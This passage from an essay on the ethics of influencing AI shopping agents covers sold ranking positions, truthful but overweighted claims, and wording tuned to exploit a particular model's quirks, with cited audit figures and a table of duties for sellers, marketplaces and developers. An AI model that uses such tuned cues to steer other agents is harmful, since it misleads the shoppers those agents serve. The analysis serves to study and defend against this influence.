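Now suppose the marketplace sells half of its top positions, and the products in the sold positions are better than the alternative only half the time. The first product is now the better one in 65% of lists (0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 50%). An agent that still assumes the figure is 80% gives position too much weight, even if every card is accurate.

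If the marketplace labels the positions it has sold, a competent agent can recover the lost information by treating the order as 80% reliable where there is no label and ignoring it where there is one. A label is therefore more useful to an agent than a general warning that some positions are for sale. But the agent has to act on the label, and in the mock store built by Allouah and colleagues, a "Sponsored" label offset only a small part of the top row's advantage for some models. The marketplace is mainly at fault if it doesn't label sold positions, but if it does and the agent disregards the labels, the fault is mainly the developer's.

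### A true claim with too much weight

Suppose B's seller truthfully writes that over 10,000 customers have chosen B. The claim is some evidence of quality, but an agent could give it far too much weight, and nobody knows exactly how much it deserves.

The same-facts test can still reveal part of the problem if researchers keep the claim fixed and change something irrelevant. Buecheler and colleagues did this with Jev, the model that returns a choice directly. The claim offset a price difference of 2.0% when Jev received the product cards as ordinary text and 10.8% when they came as structured data. The same claim can't justify both weights, so at least one is wrong.

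Blaming the seller for this would be harsh, because he stated a relevant truth and the developer built the agent that overreacts to it. His claim is harder to defend if he knows that 50,000 people chose A. If Ana also knew this, she would see B's sales as a reason to prefer A, so a choice of B based on popularity would fail the endorsement test. The marketplace can solve this problem most easily, by showing sales figures for every product in the same format.

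### Correcting an existing bias

Some sellers might use presentation to help an agent make a better choice. Suppose B costs $120 and is as good as A, but Ana's agent slightly favours A's brand because of its training. B's seller restates his return rate as "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" to cancel this bias. The agent buys B, and Ana saves $10. The influence fails the same-facts test, but Ana would endorse the result and would probably accept the method if someone explained it to her.

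Cohen describes a similar case between people. Michael has excellent advice for Rachel and plans to follow it himself, but he knows that she compulsively does the opposite of whatever he does. He gives the advice in a flat voice so that she won't suspect his plan. Cohen thinks that Michael manipulates Rachel even though he has no ulterior motive and wants her to respond to a good reason. By the same reasoning, B's seller has manipulated the agent, but it is hard to see what Ana could complain about.

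B's seller may correct too much. Suppose the brand bias is worth 5% of the price and the flattering phrase is worth 22%, as it was for GPT-4o. If the two effects add up, B would keep an advantage of about 17%, and its seller could raise his price well above A's before the agent switched. He also has a motive to see bias wherever he loses a sale. A's seller, by contrast, can't overcorrect by asking for the same wording as B's, because that only makes the cards equal. Sellers who find a bias against their products should therefore ask for equal presentation, or tell the developer, before they add a bias of their own.

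### Wording made for one model

A seller can also search for the cue that works best on a particular model. Buecheler and colleagues scored nine cues on GPT-4o, chose the strongest and tested it again on new trials. Across five pairs of headphones, the chosen cue's effect, expressed as an equivalent change in price, was 13.3 percentage points above the average of the nine.

A seller can use a manipulative design without realizing it. Klenk mentions website software that tests several designs and automatically keeps the most successful one, which may contain a dark pattern even if the site's owner only wanted more sales.

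Whether tuned wording fails the same-facts test depends on whether the seller is choosing which facts to present, such as a sales figure or an expert's recommendation, or only how to present them, as when he picks from twelve versions of one description. In either case, he fails the care test if he looks only at sales.

Adapting wording to a model can be innocent, though. If a model misreads "40 h" in a specification, writing "40 hours" prevents the error. To distinguish this from exploitation, an evaluator can check whether the new wording corrects a misunderstanding and whether it also works on other competent models. The "keep" wording doesn't correct any known misunderstanding, and it had a large effect on GPT-4o but none on Llama 3.3 70B, which suggests that it exploits a quirk. Wording that works on other models could still be exploitative, because many models share some biases, such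 as a preference for the first of two identical products.

### A boundary without a sharp edge

No single line handles all of these cases well. That is to be expected if, as Cohen (2025) argues in *Manipulation as Conceptual Metaphor*, rational persuasion and other kinds of influence are often two aspects of the same act. For example, a seller can't state a return rate on a product card without choosing words for it, so the sentence that informs the agent also frames the fact.

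Cohen treats manipulation as a cluster concept, meaning no single feature is necessary and an influence with more of the features is a more typical case. Cohen gives ten criteria: the kind of intention, its intensity, getting into the target's head, exploiting a psychological vulnerability, bypassing or subverting rational control, lack of transparency, the effect on the target, acting for the influencer's own sake, making the target a pawn in a larger plan, and how little people expect such influence in the situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that this produces a continuum without a clear boundary.

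On the cluster view, a true sentence tuned to one model's weakness might be more typical of manipulation than an invented warranty, which is odd but believable. The tuned sentence has most of the ten features, while the warranty may have fewer because inventing it takes no special understanding of the agent. The invented warranty is still clearly worse, so even a good measure of how manipulative an influence is would not measure how wrong it is.

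Cohen also thinks that people recognise manipulation by a kind of perception. That is less helpful with shopping agents, because people have a lifetime of practice with one another and very little with these agents. Hardly anyone would see a problem with "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" before reading an audit.

People can still make rules when a boundary is gradual. Speed limits are useful even though driving doesn't suddenly become dangerous at a particular speed. But rule-makers then have to decide where to draw the line based on what the rule is for.

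In *How philosophy might contribute to the practical ethics of online manipulation*, Barnhill advises people with practical aims not to spend much time deciding what counts as manipulation. She suggests they instead identify the feature that makes people call an influence manipulative and ask whether that feature is a problem. Her questions include whether the influence is covert, whether it is misleading even if true, and whether it plays on a weakness. She argues that philosophers are unlikely to agree on a definition, and that an agreed one might exclude some harmful influences.

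This works well for Ana. In the Order case, the troubling feature is a payment unrelated to quality, and in the Prior case it is praise whose source is hidden. These descriptions suggest remedies, while the word "manipulation" doesn't. But Barnhill's questions still need a standard for judging the answers. One question is whether information is skewed in one direction, which is true of nearly every product listing.

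Barnhill also recommends looking at effects on whole systems. She discusses politics, where fake accounts can make a candidate look popular and so win him real support. Shopping agents could produce a similar loop without any fake accounts. If B's seller pays for first place and agents buy 10,000 pairs, he can truthfully advertise that 10,000 customers chose B. Other agents treat this as evidence of quality, although it mostly shows that he paid. Each shopper loses only a little and each statement is true, but sales figures gradually become less informative for everyone.

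### What each line would require

| Line | Sellers | Marketplaces | Developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Make only true claims | Check important claims and rank as promised | Have the agent verify claims that could decide a purchase |
| Same facts | Accept standard wording for standard facts | Describe all products in the same format | Swap order and wording in tests, and correct large effects |
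| Openness | Disclose paid positions and paid praise | Label sold positions in a form that agents can read | Tell users when position or wording decided a choice |
| Endorsement | Include drawbacks that buyers would want to know | Show comparable facts for every product | Compare the agent's choices with those of informed shoppers |
| Care | Choose wording for what it tells the agent | Check why a profitable ranking works | Reward the agent for good choices, not completed sales |

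Truthfulness is the least demanding requirement and should apply to all sellers. Applying the same-facts line to sellers would be unreasonable if each had to test every sentence on every agent. The line suits developers, though, because they can run such tests automatically and don't need to decide how much good sound quality is worth. Marketplaces could prevent the Frame case by using a template that states every return rate in the same words.

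Endorsement would burden sellers heavily if it made them advertise the strengths of rival products. Marketplaces already have most of the relevant information. Tarsney suggests another way to supply it, by training "defensive systems" to read AI-generated statements and add missing context. Such a system could note beside B's card that A has the same return rate. Tarsney stresses that people would need to trust whoever trained it, so a marketplace that sells positions would be a poor choice to run it.

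Care is the hardest line to enforce because outsiders rarely know why a seller chose his words. AI may make this easier. Tarsney proposes that AI-generated text carry a record of the prompt that produced it. He admits that it may be impossible to hide that much information in a few sentences, so AI companies might have to keep the records themselves. If B's seller had a model write his listing, the record would show whether he asked it to describe the headphones accurately or to make shopping agents buy them.
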